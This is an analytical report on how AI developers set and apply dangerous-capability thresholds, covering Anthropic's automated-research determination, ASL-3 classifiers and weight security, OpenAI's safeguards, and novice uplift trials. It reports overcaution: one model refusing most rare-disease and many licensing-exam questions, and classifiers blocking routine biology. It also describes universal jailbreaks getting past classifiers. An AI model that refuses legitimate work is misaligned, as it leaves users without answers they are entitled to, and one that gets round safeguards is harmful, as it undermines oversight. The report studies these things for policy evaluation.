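Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the code each of the company's engineers contributed per day had risen eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that an eightfold rise would imply that researchers' total output had more than doubled, if the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion. Even if he is right, a doubling of researchers' output is well short of Anthropic's threshold.

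By August 2026, Anthropic was judging its models against the July definition. It reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. It also acknowledged that its clearest tests no longer registered improvements. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), this lowered its confidence in the ruling. However, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a passage from the private version of the report in which Anthropic called it "plausible" that the overall speed-up did exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in that version.

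A gap of 0.03 is far too small to show whether the result is below or above the threshold when the estimate is this uncertain. Anthropic's 2025 rule would have called for a precautionary designation in such a case. The 2026 policy has no such default for this threshold, which is met only if Anthropic determines that it is.

### The November determination

Anthropic changed its position over two weeks, in successive versions of its prospectus. In the 2 November version, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. Zinner notes that the company also dropped a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

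A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers. The two statements are compatible because the system card is about one model, while the prospectus is about where the company's research is heading. They would have been harder to reconcile under the February definition, which was about what "a model" could do.

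On 5 November, between the two amendments, METR published the results of an investigation inside the company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that capabilities were probably improving about twice as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. When METR included other developers' models in the analysis, its estimate of the speedup fell to 1.4.

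Cotra, who works at METR but was not involved in the investigation, thought these findings showed that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought a speed-up of this size had obviously been happening.

The policy's threshold may be harder to meet than Cotra's reading suggests. She compared the new pace with the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, but Anthropic also has to compare it with the pace it would expect now without AI. If the earlier rate is 1 and the current rate is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9. If a fifth of that acceleration had other causes, the rate without AI would be about 1.18, and the current rate would be only 1.6 times that. To be double the rate without AI, the current rate would have to be about 2.7, near the top of METR's interval. This calculation assumes that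 the contributions of AI and other causes simply add up, and the 80 percent share attributed to AI is itself a guess.

METR's central figures therefore suggest that Anthropic was approaching the threshold but had not clearly crossed it, which fits a determination based on expected progress. Zinner defends relying on expectations, arguing that a company that waited for a confirmed trend would make its safety decisions after the research they were supposed to govern. But he also points out that the public cannot check the forecasts. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when.

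### What the determination obliged Anthropic to do

For this threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security research projects, keep detailed logs of all critical AI development, and systematically check how its models behave. It also plans to test its own safeguards more effectively than outside bounty hunters do, and to publish Risk Reports on its progress, with external review.

Some of this was finished before the determination. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April 2026. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that on 6 October the company met its goal for testing its safeguards, almost three months early. The plan did not require Anthropic to pause development or to reach the level of security it recommends for the whole industry.

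Anthropic's firmest duty is to complete an external review when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. Williams and Freund call this a very high bar. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the automated-research threshold. Read literally, a determination about future models does not trigger the duty, because Anthropic had not identified any existing model as having crossed the threshold. A more generous reading is that the determination does trigger it, since Anthropic wrote that it intended the threshold to reflect its definition of highly capable models. The company told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications" and that further reports would follow.

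### Did the definition move before or after the evidence?

Outsiders can judge changes like these partly by their timing. If a developer rewrites a threshold while its models are still far below it, the new wording cannot have been chosen to exempt a particular model. A later change may still be made in good faith, because people often discover a definition's flaws only when they have to apply it. But by then the developer knows which wording its models would meet, so it should explain the change more thoroughly.

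The March 2025 split came about eight months before Anthropic admitted, in the Opus 4.5 system card, that the threshold was getting harder to rule out. The February 2026 change does worse on this test, because Anthropic removed the entry-level threshold two weeks after repeating that admission for Opus 4.6. The April clarification followed within six weeks. It excluded reading the threshold as doubled productivity, a standard that some staff surveys might already have met.

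The July change took effect on 8 July, one week before the date for which the August report assessed Anthropic's models. The timing looks bad, but the new baseline may not have affected the result, because the comparison already in the April version is harder to satisfy on METR's central figures. The switch from "could lead" to "seems likely" might have mattered more, but outsiders cannot tell without the redacted evidence.

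The November determination counts in Anthropic's favour, because the company declared the threshold met under its strictest definition. But the declaration was fairly easy to make, given how little the policy required as a result.

Someone judging the change can learn more by applying the old and new wording to the same model. If both give the same verdict, the timing of the change hardly matters. There is no verdict on whether any model in the August report could do all the work of an entry-level researcher, a question Anthropic's policy required it to answer until February 2026. A developer that changes a threshold when its models are close to meeting it could reasonably publish the verdicts under both wordings for at least one reporting cycle.

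## Applying the safeguards and counting their cost

After designating Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had to meet the ASL-3 Standard's requirements for both deployment and security. For deployment, it had to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's weapons-related abilities, and for security, "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". Both phrases leave a lot of room for interpretation, so the strictness of the designation depended on how Anthropic read them.

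### Making misuse harder

Anthropic's experts thought a novice would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. To get that much help from a model trained to refuse, the novice would need a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past the refusals on most questions in a subject. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) says that when the company wrote the standard, such jailbreaks were widely available and easy for almost anyone to use. Most of the new deployment safeguards were meant to make them less available and harder to use.

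The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate language models that check users' messages and Claude's responses and block a narrow range of dangerous content. Anthropic listed prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, generated artificial examples of each, and trained the classifiers on them. An attacker now has to bypass the classifiers as well as get Claude to answer.

Anthropic expected some attacks to succeed, so it added ways to find and fix gaps in its safeguards. Slower, more powerful classifiers search conversations after the model has answered, which helps Anthropic estimate how often the first classifiers miss something or block a harmless request. A bug bounty pays $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak, and contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen access keys.

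When Anthropic learns of a jailbreak, it can use a language model to generate many variations and train a new classifier on them. In a test on past attacks, this reduced the success rate of later attacks from 11 percent to 0.53 percent. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluation one to two hours, although deploying the new classifier could take days.

Anthropic expected effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to exist on at most 10 to 20 percent of days. If the safeguards prevented harm in proportion to the days without such a jailbreak, they would prevent 80 to 90 percent of it, close to the r = 0.8 in the earlier cost formula. They might do better against an attacker who needs weeks of uninterrupted help, and much worse against one who can get a usable plan in a single session. Anthropic was not confident about how likely the second case was.

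The forecast rested partly on tests of other classifiers. In a public challenge, 339 people got past an earlier set on the first of eight questions, but only four got past them on all eight, after an average of about 50 hours. Those classifiers covered chemical weapons. The ones Anthropic deployed were smaller and tuned to block fewer harmless requests, so they may have been easier to beat. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) later reported four universal jailbreaks of a previous-generation system, which took testers an average of 27 hours to find.

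At launch, the classifiers for Opus 4 covered only biological weapons, although the CBRN-3 threshold also includes chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. Anthropic did not intend the new deployment measures to stop jailbreaks that work on only a few questions, or to keep people from looking up single facts that are easy to find elsewhere.

Anthropic interpreted "robust" as requiring "significant obstacles" on the most likely routes to harm, and acknowledged that stricter readings were possible. One criterion in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sounds stricter, since it required tests showing that realistic attackers were "highly unlikely" to be able to consistently extract information that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe.

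### Protecting the weights

Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls. To get temporary access to the model weights, an employee must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Company computers run only approved software, which stops simpler malware. Some changes to sensitive code need extra review.

The most unusual control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It works because the weights are very large. Copying one terabyte of weights would take about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second but more than nine days at 10 megabits per second, which would give the security team time to notice. In May 2025 Anthropic called its limits preliminary and expected to tighten them until stealing the weights undetected became very difficult.

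The standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, some employees, and state hackers who use broad, untargeted methods. It excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and state programmes that specifically target Anthropic. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level should not add much to the harm these attackers can already do. That justification would no longer hold if Anthropic could not rule out that a model had reached CBRN-4, the next threshold.

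### OpenAI's safeguards for High capability

OpenAI used many of the same measures for ChatGPT agent two months later.

| Measure | Anthropic, ASL-3 Standard | OpenAI, High safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Content blocked | Narrow range of weapons-related help | Weapons help and detailed help with high-risk biology |
| Live screening | Classifiers on inputs and outputs | Topic filter, then a reasoning model |
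| Later checks | Offline monitoring | Automated and human review, account bans |
| Outside testers | Bug bounty of up to $26,000 | Bug bounty, by invitation and application |
| Exemptions | Vetted organisations | Trusted access programme, still in preparation |
| Weights | Over 100 new controls, with a list of attackers covered | Access, network and monitoring controls, with no such list |

The two companies' safeguards differ most in what they block. OpenAI trained the model never to give detailed, practical help on dual-use biology, work that could serve either medicine or weapons. OpenAI's category of high-risk dual-use biology includes some vaccine and drug research, so its safeguards restricted legitimate biologists more than Anthropic said its own did. OpenAI also relied more openly on punishment, banning users who sought help with biological weapons and reserving the right to report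 extreme cases to the police.

OpenAI published more about how often each layer fails. On its hardest test prompts, the model alone gave unsafe answers 12.1 percent of the time. The topic filter recognised 96 percent of biology content, and the reasoning model caught 83.8 percent of the dangerous content in a set of difficult examples. If the layers failed independently, the share of unsafe answers getting through would be

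0.121 × (1 − 0.96 × 0.838) ≈ 0.024,

or about 2.4 percent. The true share could be higher, because a prompt that confuses one model may well confuse another, and OpenAI measured the layers on different test sets. An attacker would also have to keep succeeding for weeks without losing the account.

Outside testers found weaknesses in ChatGPT agent before its release. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions, and OpenAI patched all of them. The testing organisation FAR.AI found three partial weaknesses and warned that the system's heavy reliance on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use could be a single point of failure. FAR.AI still thought ChatGPT agent was more resistant than comparable models it had tested.

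### Computing costs

The first public figures came from a research version of Anthropic's classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations, which is 19 extra refusals. They also increased computing costs by 23 percent. Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that these increases made the system less practical.

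Cunningham and colleagues' new system needs much less computing because it does most of its screening with a simple test of the main model's internal activity, which the model has to compute anyway. Only suspicious exchanges go on to a check that takes more computing. They describe an intermediate design that needed about 50 percent more computing than the last generation, and a final one that needs less than a fortieth as much as the intermediate one. The final system therefore needs just under 4 percent of the last generation's extra computing. If the last generation still added 23 percent, the new system adds less than 1 percent.

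| System | Extra computing | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Research version, January 2025 | 23% | 0.38 points more |
| Claude Opus 4 at launch, May 2025 | "Moderate" | No rate published |
| New system, January 2026 | Under 1% (estimate) | 0.05% of traffic flagged |

The new system achieved these savings without weakening protection. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found one method that made it answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. Expert testers outside the bounty programme broke an earlier version of the design, though this took substantial effort and automated tools.

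In the earlier cost formula, a lower C justifies safeguards for models that are less likely to be dangerous and makes the safeguards easier to keep. If computing were the only cost, this drop would lower the cut-off for applying them by a factor of about 27. But computing was probably never the largest burden for biologists.

### Refused requests and lost research

A refusal rate of 0.05 percent is an average over all requests, and most users never ask about biology, so the rate for biologists could be much higher. If one conversation in 500 concerned advanced biology and the classifiers blocked a fifth of those, the overall rate would be only 0.04 percent.

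Anthropic's tests suggest that this is realistic. When it retrained its classifiers against new jailbreaks, false positives on a public set of graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 percent. The company thought it could probably reverse the rise by training on more harmless biology. Each defence added quickly against new attacks can also block more ordinary science.

OpenAI made a similar trade-off, saying it had deliberately tuned its system to catch dangerous content even though this would interfere with some safe uses. In the difficult test set, 64.7 percent of the content its reasoning model flagged was dangerous, and the rest, about a third, was safe. That set was full of borderline cases, so the share among ordinary users could be quite different.

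The refusal problem looked much worse in mid-2026. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave four models eight sets of medical questions. Claude Fable 5 refused a large share of the questions in six of the sets.

| Question set | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist exams with images (MedXpertQA MM) | 400 | 8.0% |
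| Specialist exams, text (MedXpertQA) | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| US medical licensing exam (MedQA) | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| Research abstracts (PubMedQA) | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| Tissue images (PathVQA) | 171 | 41.5% |
| Rare disease diagnosis (RareBench) | 1,122 | 99.4% |

Fable 5 refused none of the 429 questions in the other two sets, both on radiology. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4 percent of the questions in any of the four text sets. Fable 5 was right on 96.6 percent of the licensing exam questions it answered, so its refusals deprived users of correct answers. Most of the exam questions it refused were about basic science rather than patient care.

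Okonkwo and colleagues did not establish what caused the refusals. Anthropic's system blocked the questions, often before the model had written anything, but this does not show that the ASL-3 classifiers were responsible. With the clinical role removed from the rare disease prompt, Fable 5 still refused 90.7 percent of the questions it had refused before. The results are for one model in July 2026 and may not hold for its successors. Still, they show that a hospital or biology laboratory can infer very little from a low average refusal rate about how often its own questions will be refused.

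Safeguards can obstruct legitimate work without stopping anyone dangerous. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of models and the software that runs them as agents. It found significant refusal rates on routine biology tasks, yet the models missed many concealed threats. The paper attributes both problems partly to safeguards that react more to a request's wording than to the biology behind it. Blocking more requests in the same way would obstruct more legitimate work without necessarily reducing the risk.

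*BioTIER* (2026) compared 52 models and found that a model can refuse more of the dangerous questions without refusing more biology questions in general. The models' refusal rates on questions they should have refused differed by more than 90 percentage points, but most models answered the large majority of harmless questions.

Exemptions let some of the lost research go ahead, but not everyone can get one. Anthropic offered them to organisations it had an established relationship with, after checking their legitimacy, security and record of following its rules. A university or drug company can probably pass these checks more easily than a new company or an independent researcher. Exemptions also create a risk, because an attacker could steal an exempt user's access keys.

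### Staff time

Anthropic expected the ASL-3 security standard to require 5 to 10 percent of its employees to work on security or closely related tasks. In May 2025 the figure was 5.2 percent. The designation doesn't account for all of this staffing, since the company would have needed security staff under ASL-2 as well.

People also have to vet customers, judge bounty reports, investigate suspicious accounts and approve colleagues' access to the weights, and this labour is harder to count. Anthropic said its extra code reviews did not significantly slow its engineers, partly because Claude helped with routine changes. Neither company published the total hours spent on this work or what blocked requests cost its customers, so outsiders cannot fully calculate C.

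Anthropic has kept the main measures for ASL-3 models. A later Risk Report still lists classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty, although version 3.4 of the company's policy discusses the ASL levels only in an appendix.

### The change eight days before launch

On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was about to apply. The old wording explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees working for a foreign government. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders". The latter term covers anyone, regardless of skill, who has lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access.

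Anthropic called this "a minor revision" to a footnote. The significance of the change depends on how many employees have such access, and Anthropic did not say. Critics suspected that a large share of the technical staff could have it, since the policy did not define what counts as a system that processes weights.

Anthropic gave its reasons in the version 2.2 changelog. For CBRN-3, it was mainly worried about large numbers of people using an unprotected model, which it thought was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. It thought the few employees who might be able to steal the weights added little to that risk. For the lower automated-research threshold, it was mainly worried about internal sabotage by AI systems, which generally does not depend on stolen weights.

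The argument about biology is reasonable but incomplete. One thief with a private copy is less dangerous than a jailbreak that anyone can find online, but a thief could also publish or sell the weights. In its report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic warned that stolen weights would give attackers the "persistent and unfettered access" at the centre of its threat model. In its safeguards report, it considered a stolen model unlikely to become widely available, but this was partly because the weights would be hard to steal, so a company cannot safely use that conclusion to relax the controls that make theft hard.

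Critics also argued that criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. The standard still required protection against organised cybercrime, which is difficult to provide if an employee could steal the weights, because a criminal who controlled that employee's account might be able to do the same. Requiring a second person's approval helps against both threats, and Anthropic had introduced that control anyway. It also said it would keep working on protection against more sophisticated insiders. The revision's effect on Anthropic's commitments is therefore clearer than its effect on the company's practices.

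The objection about automated research was that theft could matter there too, because a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own work. This objection is stronger for later models than for Opus 4, but the standard had to be good enough for every model up to the next threshold, including ones much more useful to a thief.

The timing led some critics to suspect that Anthropic's controls did not meet the old wording. If so, the company could have breached its own policy once it could not clear Opus 4. But the evidence does not establish this, because Anthropic may have met the old standard and decided it was too expensive to maintain, or it may have used temporary measures, which the policy allowed if they gave the same level of assurance.

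The revision did not change the burden of proof, but ASL-3 now required less. A designation is only as strict as the standard it triggers, so a developer can weaken a precaution by relaxing that standard, without changing a threshold or a test result. Anthropic could have addressed much of the suspicion by stating whether its controls met the old wording on 13 May and roughly how many employees the new exclusion covered.

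## Confirming or lifting a provisional designation

When Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 Standard in May 2025, it promised to keep testing the model. It wrote that if it concluded Opus 4 had not passed the CBRN-3 threshold, "we may remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections". Anthropic did not set a date for reaching this conclusion or describe what result would justify it, and "may" left the company free to keep the protections even if it reached that conclusion.

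### What became of the designations

Nine months later, Anthropic had still not determined whether Opus 4 met the threshold. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it wrote that it still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4 and its more advanced models, and that its ASL-3 models "potentially" met the threshold. The report included no newer results from human testing of Anthropic's frontier models. For Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, Anthropic reused the planning-trial and red-teaming results from Opus 4.

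In September 2025, Anthropic ran its weapons classifiers only on the Opus 4 family. By February 2026, it also required ASL-3 safeguards for the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6, because it now required them for any model that appeared about as capable as Opus 4 in automated tests.

Later models inherited the designation in the same way. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to say with full confidence whether Claude Opus 5 crossed the CB-1 threshold, its newer name for the chemical and biological part of CBRN-3. It applied the safeguards because Opus 5 was more capable than models it had already "conservatively treated" as having crossed it. Anthropic gave the same reason for Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. The comparison shows that Mythos 5.1 needs at least as much protection as Opus 4 did, but nobody had established how much that was.

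| Designation | What happened next |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, biology (May 2025) | Left open |
| Later Claude models, biology | Inherited by comparison and left open in the detailed assessments |
| ChatGPT agent, biology (July 2025) | No later verdict known |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, cybersecurity, High (February 2026) | No later verdict known |
| GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity, Critical (August 2026) | Confirmed after 25 days |
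| GPT-6 Astra, biology (September 2026) | Described both as reaching High and as treated as High |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, biology (November 2026) | Described as meeting High |

Neither company is known to have lifted a designation. The only clear confirmation is in cybersecurity, where OpenAI could watch the model carry out attacks. OpenAI also wrote that its GPT-6.2 models "meet" the High threshold in biology, but its published test results do not explain the firmer wording.

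Anthropic came close to confirming a biological designation in August 2026. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports company tests showing that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". But the post is largely about sophisticated attackers, including state weapons programmes, whereas CB-1 is about people with basic technical training. A month later, the company still described its CB-1 designation as conservative.

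Anthropic did not apply the designation to some smaller models, keeping Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Haiku 4.5 under ASL-2. Haiku 4.5 scored 76 percent on the first long virology task, below the rule-in threshold of 80 percent, while Opus 4 scored 83 percent. Anthropic says it saves its expensive uplift trials for models like Haiku 4.5, where the result could change which safeguards apply. The highest planning uplift it reports for an ASL-2 model is Sonnet 4's 1.70, so it either did not run the trial with Haiku 4.5 or found no more uplift than that. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give only "limited" uplift to people who could not otherwise develop such weapons, a milder description than it gave Opus 5 a month later.

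OpenAI has tended to designate whole families, including the cheapest model in GPT-5.6. Its main exception in biology was gpt-oss.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best follow-up evidence on Opus 4 comes from a randomized trial run by the research organisation Active Site. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial as the largest and longest of its kind. The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body through which Anthropic had said it was co-sponsoring a large laboratory study.

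The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. From 26 June to 22 August 2025, they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet and AI models. The staff who assessed the results did not know who was in which group.

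The participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring liquids accurately, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments. They had to choose the materials they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked.

The group with AI could use Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and OpenAI models including o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available during the trial. The safety classifiers were off, so the trial measured the help people could get without them.

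Before the trial, the researchers had chosen completion of the three middle tasks (cells, DNA and virus) as the main outcome.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Ratio | 95% interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Growing cells, everyone | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | p = 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | p = 0.025 |
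| Typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |

AI made no significant difference to the main outcome. It seems to have helped with growing cells, where the group with AI succeeded about six days earlier and needed fewer attempts. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, more people completed the step with AI than without it. A statistical model that pools the tasks, which the team chose after seeing the data, gives an 85.5 percent probability that AI helps at least a little.

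The participants' records suggest why the benefit was small. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices had trouble noticing these errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, and 40 percent of the group with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine.

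### Did the trial clear Opus 4?

There is a good argument that it did. Anthropic originally calculated its limit of 2.8, the highest uplift it considered acceptable, for a real-world trial. Both intervals in the table end at 2.62, just below that limit. Participants could also use models other than Opus 4, and if access to several models gave little help, Opus 4 alone would probably not have given much more.

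But the result for the core tasks is based on nine successes. If six people in the group with AI had succeeded instead of four, the interval would have extended above 3. Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. The actual rates were so low that, by the team's calculation, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

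The counts are about 2.6 times as probable if AI made no difference as if it doubled the success rate, using the best-fitting base rate in each case. Suppose doubling the success rate would put a model over the threshold, and the developer had given a doubling a 10 percent probability. The trial should lower that to about 4 percent, which is still above the 2.5 percent at which safeguards became worthwhile in the earlier illustration. The trial is much stronger evidence against very large effects, since the counts are about 40 times as probable if AI made no difference as if it increased the success rate fivefold.

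The trial also left out planning an attack, obtaining materials and combining the steps into one project. The effects of help at successive stages can multiply. If the planning uplift of 2.53 and the pooled laboratory estimate of 1.42 measured how much the chance of completing each of two independent stages improved, the overall uplift would be about 3.6, above Anthropic's threshold. This calculation is only illustrative, because the planning trial gave partial credit for incomplete plans, but it shows why a low figure for laboratory work is not enough by itself to clear a model.

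The trial therefore justified lowering the estimate of the danger from Opus 4 and publishing an explanation of what doubt remained. Anthropic's February Risk Report came out the same month, and its summary of the evidence on these weapons did not include the trial.

Before seeing the trial's results, experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted completion rates of 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk moved into a notably narrower range once respondents had seen the results and each other's forecasts. The respondents also thought that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

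### Later trials tested experts

In 2026 Anthropic's human trials moved towards participants with more training. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published that spring, covers two trials, one on planning virology work and one on catastrophic biological scenarios. Biologists with PhDs scored about 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, a ratio of 1.7, but no plan was judged fully workable.

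In an exercise with Mythos 5.1, five biologists with PhDs, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had generalists. The specialists scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell which submissions were theirs, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. No team worked without it, so the exercise doesn't measure uplift.

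These studies mainly inform the next threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons. Anthropic ruled it out for Mythos 5.1, largely because experts found the model's judgment and original ideas weak. In an outside review of that decision, MCNAIR objected that the human evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three assessing chemical weapons. Neither study repeats the laboratory trial with novices, so they cannot settle the original question about Opus 4.

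### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic uses "zone of ambiguity" for a period when quick tests no longer show that a model's risk is low but do not show that it is high either. It gave this ambiguity as one reason for rewriting its policy in February 2026.

A test for a dangerous capability loses its value as more harmless models pass it. Suppose that a model has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous and that every dangerous model would pass a certain biology test. If the model fails, the developer can rule the danger out. If only 5 percent of harmless models pass, a pass raises the probability of danger from 10 to 69 percent. If 90 percent of them pass, it rises only to 11 percent. As models in general learn more biology, the test moves from the first case to the second, and a pass leaves the developer's estimate roughly where it started.

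A laboratory trial can provide better evidence, but it takes too long to inform a release decision. Companies usually have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release, according to a researcher who worked on the Active Site trial (METR, 2026). That trial lasted eight weeks, and four people spent more than a year on the project. Four new frontier models came out while the participants were still in the laboratory.

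Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, nine months after the release of Opus 4, when Anthropic's best model was Opus 4.6. On SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, scores rose from below 40 percent for Opus 4 to 48 percent for Opus 4.6 and 59 percent for Opus 5. Because the later models score so much higher, a trial of the 2025 models cannot clear them.

Money is a smaller obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, while METR estimates that LAB-Bench cost $2.9 million to develop. METR thinks people who can run such studies are harder to find than funding, and proposes large trials about every six months, each covering several models. Developers would still run quick tests on each new model and use the trial results to interpret the scores. This approach only works when a company can tighten its safeguards after release, so it does not suit open-weight models. It also fails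 if the stakes are too high to wait for the next trial.

Trial results that arrive late can still be useful for smaller models. If a trial shows that last year's best model gives novices little help, a cheaper new model with similar abilities may not need the full safeguards. A developer that recorded the older model's test scores alongside its trial result can compare the new model's scores with them instead of running another trial.

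### Should a precaution be permanent?

A standing precaution is simple and usually safe. Staff do not have to reassess whether each new model needs it, and nobody has an incentive to produce a reassuring result just before a launch. Anthropic argues that determining exactly whether a model has crossed the threshold is "less consequential" once the safeguards are in place.

That is true of the decision about safeguards, but other people need the answer too. A government deciding whether to worry about an open-weight model as capable as Opus 4 learns little from knowing that Anthropic has never cleared Opus 4. If every new frontier model receives the same label, nobody can use the label to tell which models are more dangerous, and critics can reasonably ask whether any evidence would change the company's mind.

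A permanent precaution also gives a company less reason to test its model. If the safeguards will stay whatever a trial finds, the company pays for the trial and saves nothing from a good result. Anthropic ran no human trials or expert red-teaming for Opus 5 because the model did not appear to go beyond Mythos 5. That reason was sensible, but a series of such decisions could leave nobody measuring the effect on novices.

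Companies can make a precaution less restrictive without lifting it. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because developing more precise filters first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. On 7 August 2026 it announced an update that, in its tests, redirected about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. The reduction came from rewriting the classifier's rules and retraining it, not from evidence that Fable 5 was safer. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so professional biologists benefited much less than patients and students.

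Anthropic has also adjusted other ASL-3 measures. It put less emphasis on offline monitoring because the results rarely led to action, and it allowed one life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers. It made these changes without resolving whether the dangerous capabilities that prompted the precaution can be ruled out.

For frontier models, keeping the safeguards is the better default, since no laboratory trial with novices has tested the current models. The case for keeping them permanently is much weaker for older and smaller models, which existing trials do provide evidence about. Lifting an unnecessary precaution on those models would show that evidence can change the decision.

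### A procedure for reviewing a designation

METR recommends that developers decide in advance which trial results would trigger safeguards. They should also decide in advance which results would lift those safeguards. The table shows what a developer could record on the day it designates a model, using Opus 4 as an example. The numbers in the last four rows are suggestions, not Anthropic's rules.

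| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and threshold | The exact version tested and the full wording of CBRN-3 on that day |
| Reason | Planning uplift of 2.53, too close to 2.8; one virology score above the rule-in line |
| Safeguards | Each measure and all the traffic it must cover |
| Cost | Computing, staff hours and the refusal rate among biologists |
| Probability | 10 percent that the model is over the threshold |
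| Result that lifts it | The 95 percent interval for combined planning and laboratory uplift ends below 2.8 |
| Result that confirms it | The same interval starts above 2.8 |
| Decision and deadline | A named officer decides within six months, after an outside reviewer has seen all the evidence |

The designation's entry on safeguards should be specific enough to check. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026, a gap that covered 133 million chats. If a designation lists every kind of traffic, auditors can compare that list with the logs.

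Choosing in advance which result would lift the designation also lets the developer calculate how large the trial has to be. Suppose the true uplift is 1.4 and 6.6 percent of people succeed without AI, as in the Active Site trial. The developer would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of an interval that ends below 2.8. If 30 percent succeeded without AI, because the tasks were easier or participants had more time, about 60 people per group would be enough. A pilot study to find tasks of the right difficulty could therefore save far more than it costs.

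The officer who decides whether to lift, confirm or extend a designation should not be responsible for the product's sales, and should publish the reasons for every decision. Since April 2026, Anthropic has let its Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers, so the Trust could prompt an outside check.

If the deadline passes without a clear result, the safeguards should stay in place. The developer should publish its updated probability that the model has crossed the capability threshold, say what evidence is missing, and set a date for the next review. It should also review the designation whenever it changes the threshold's wording.

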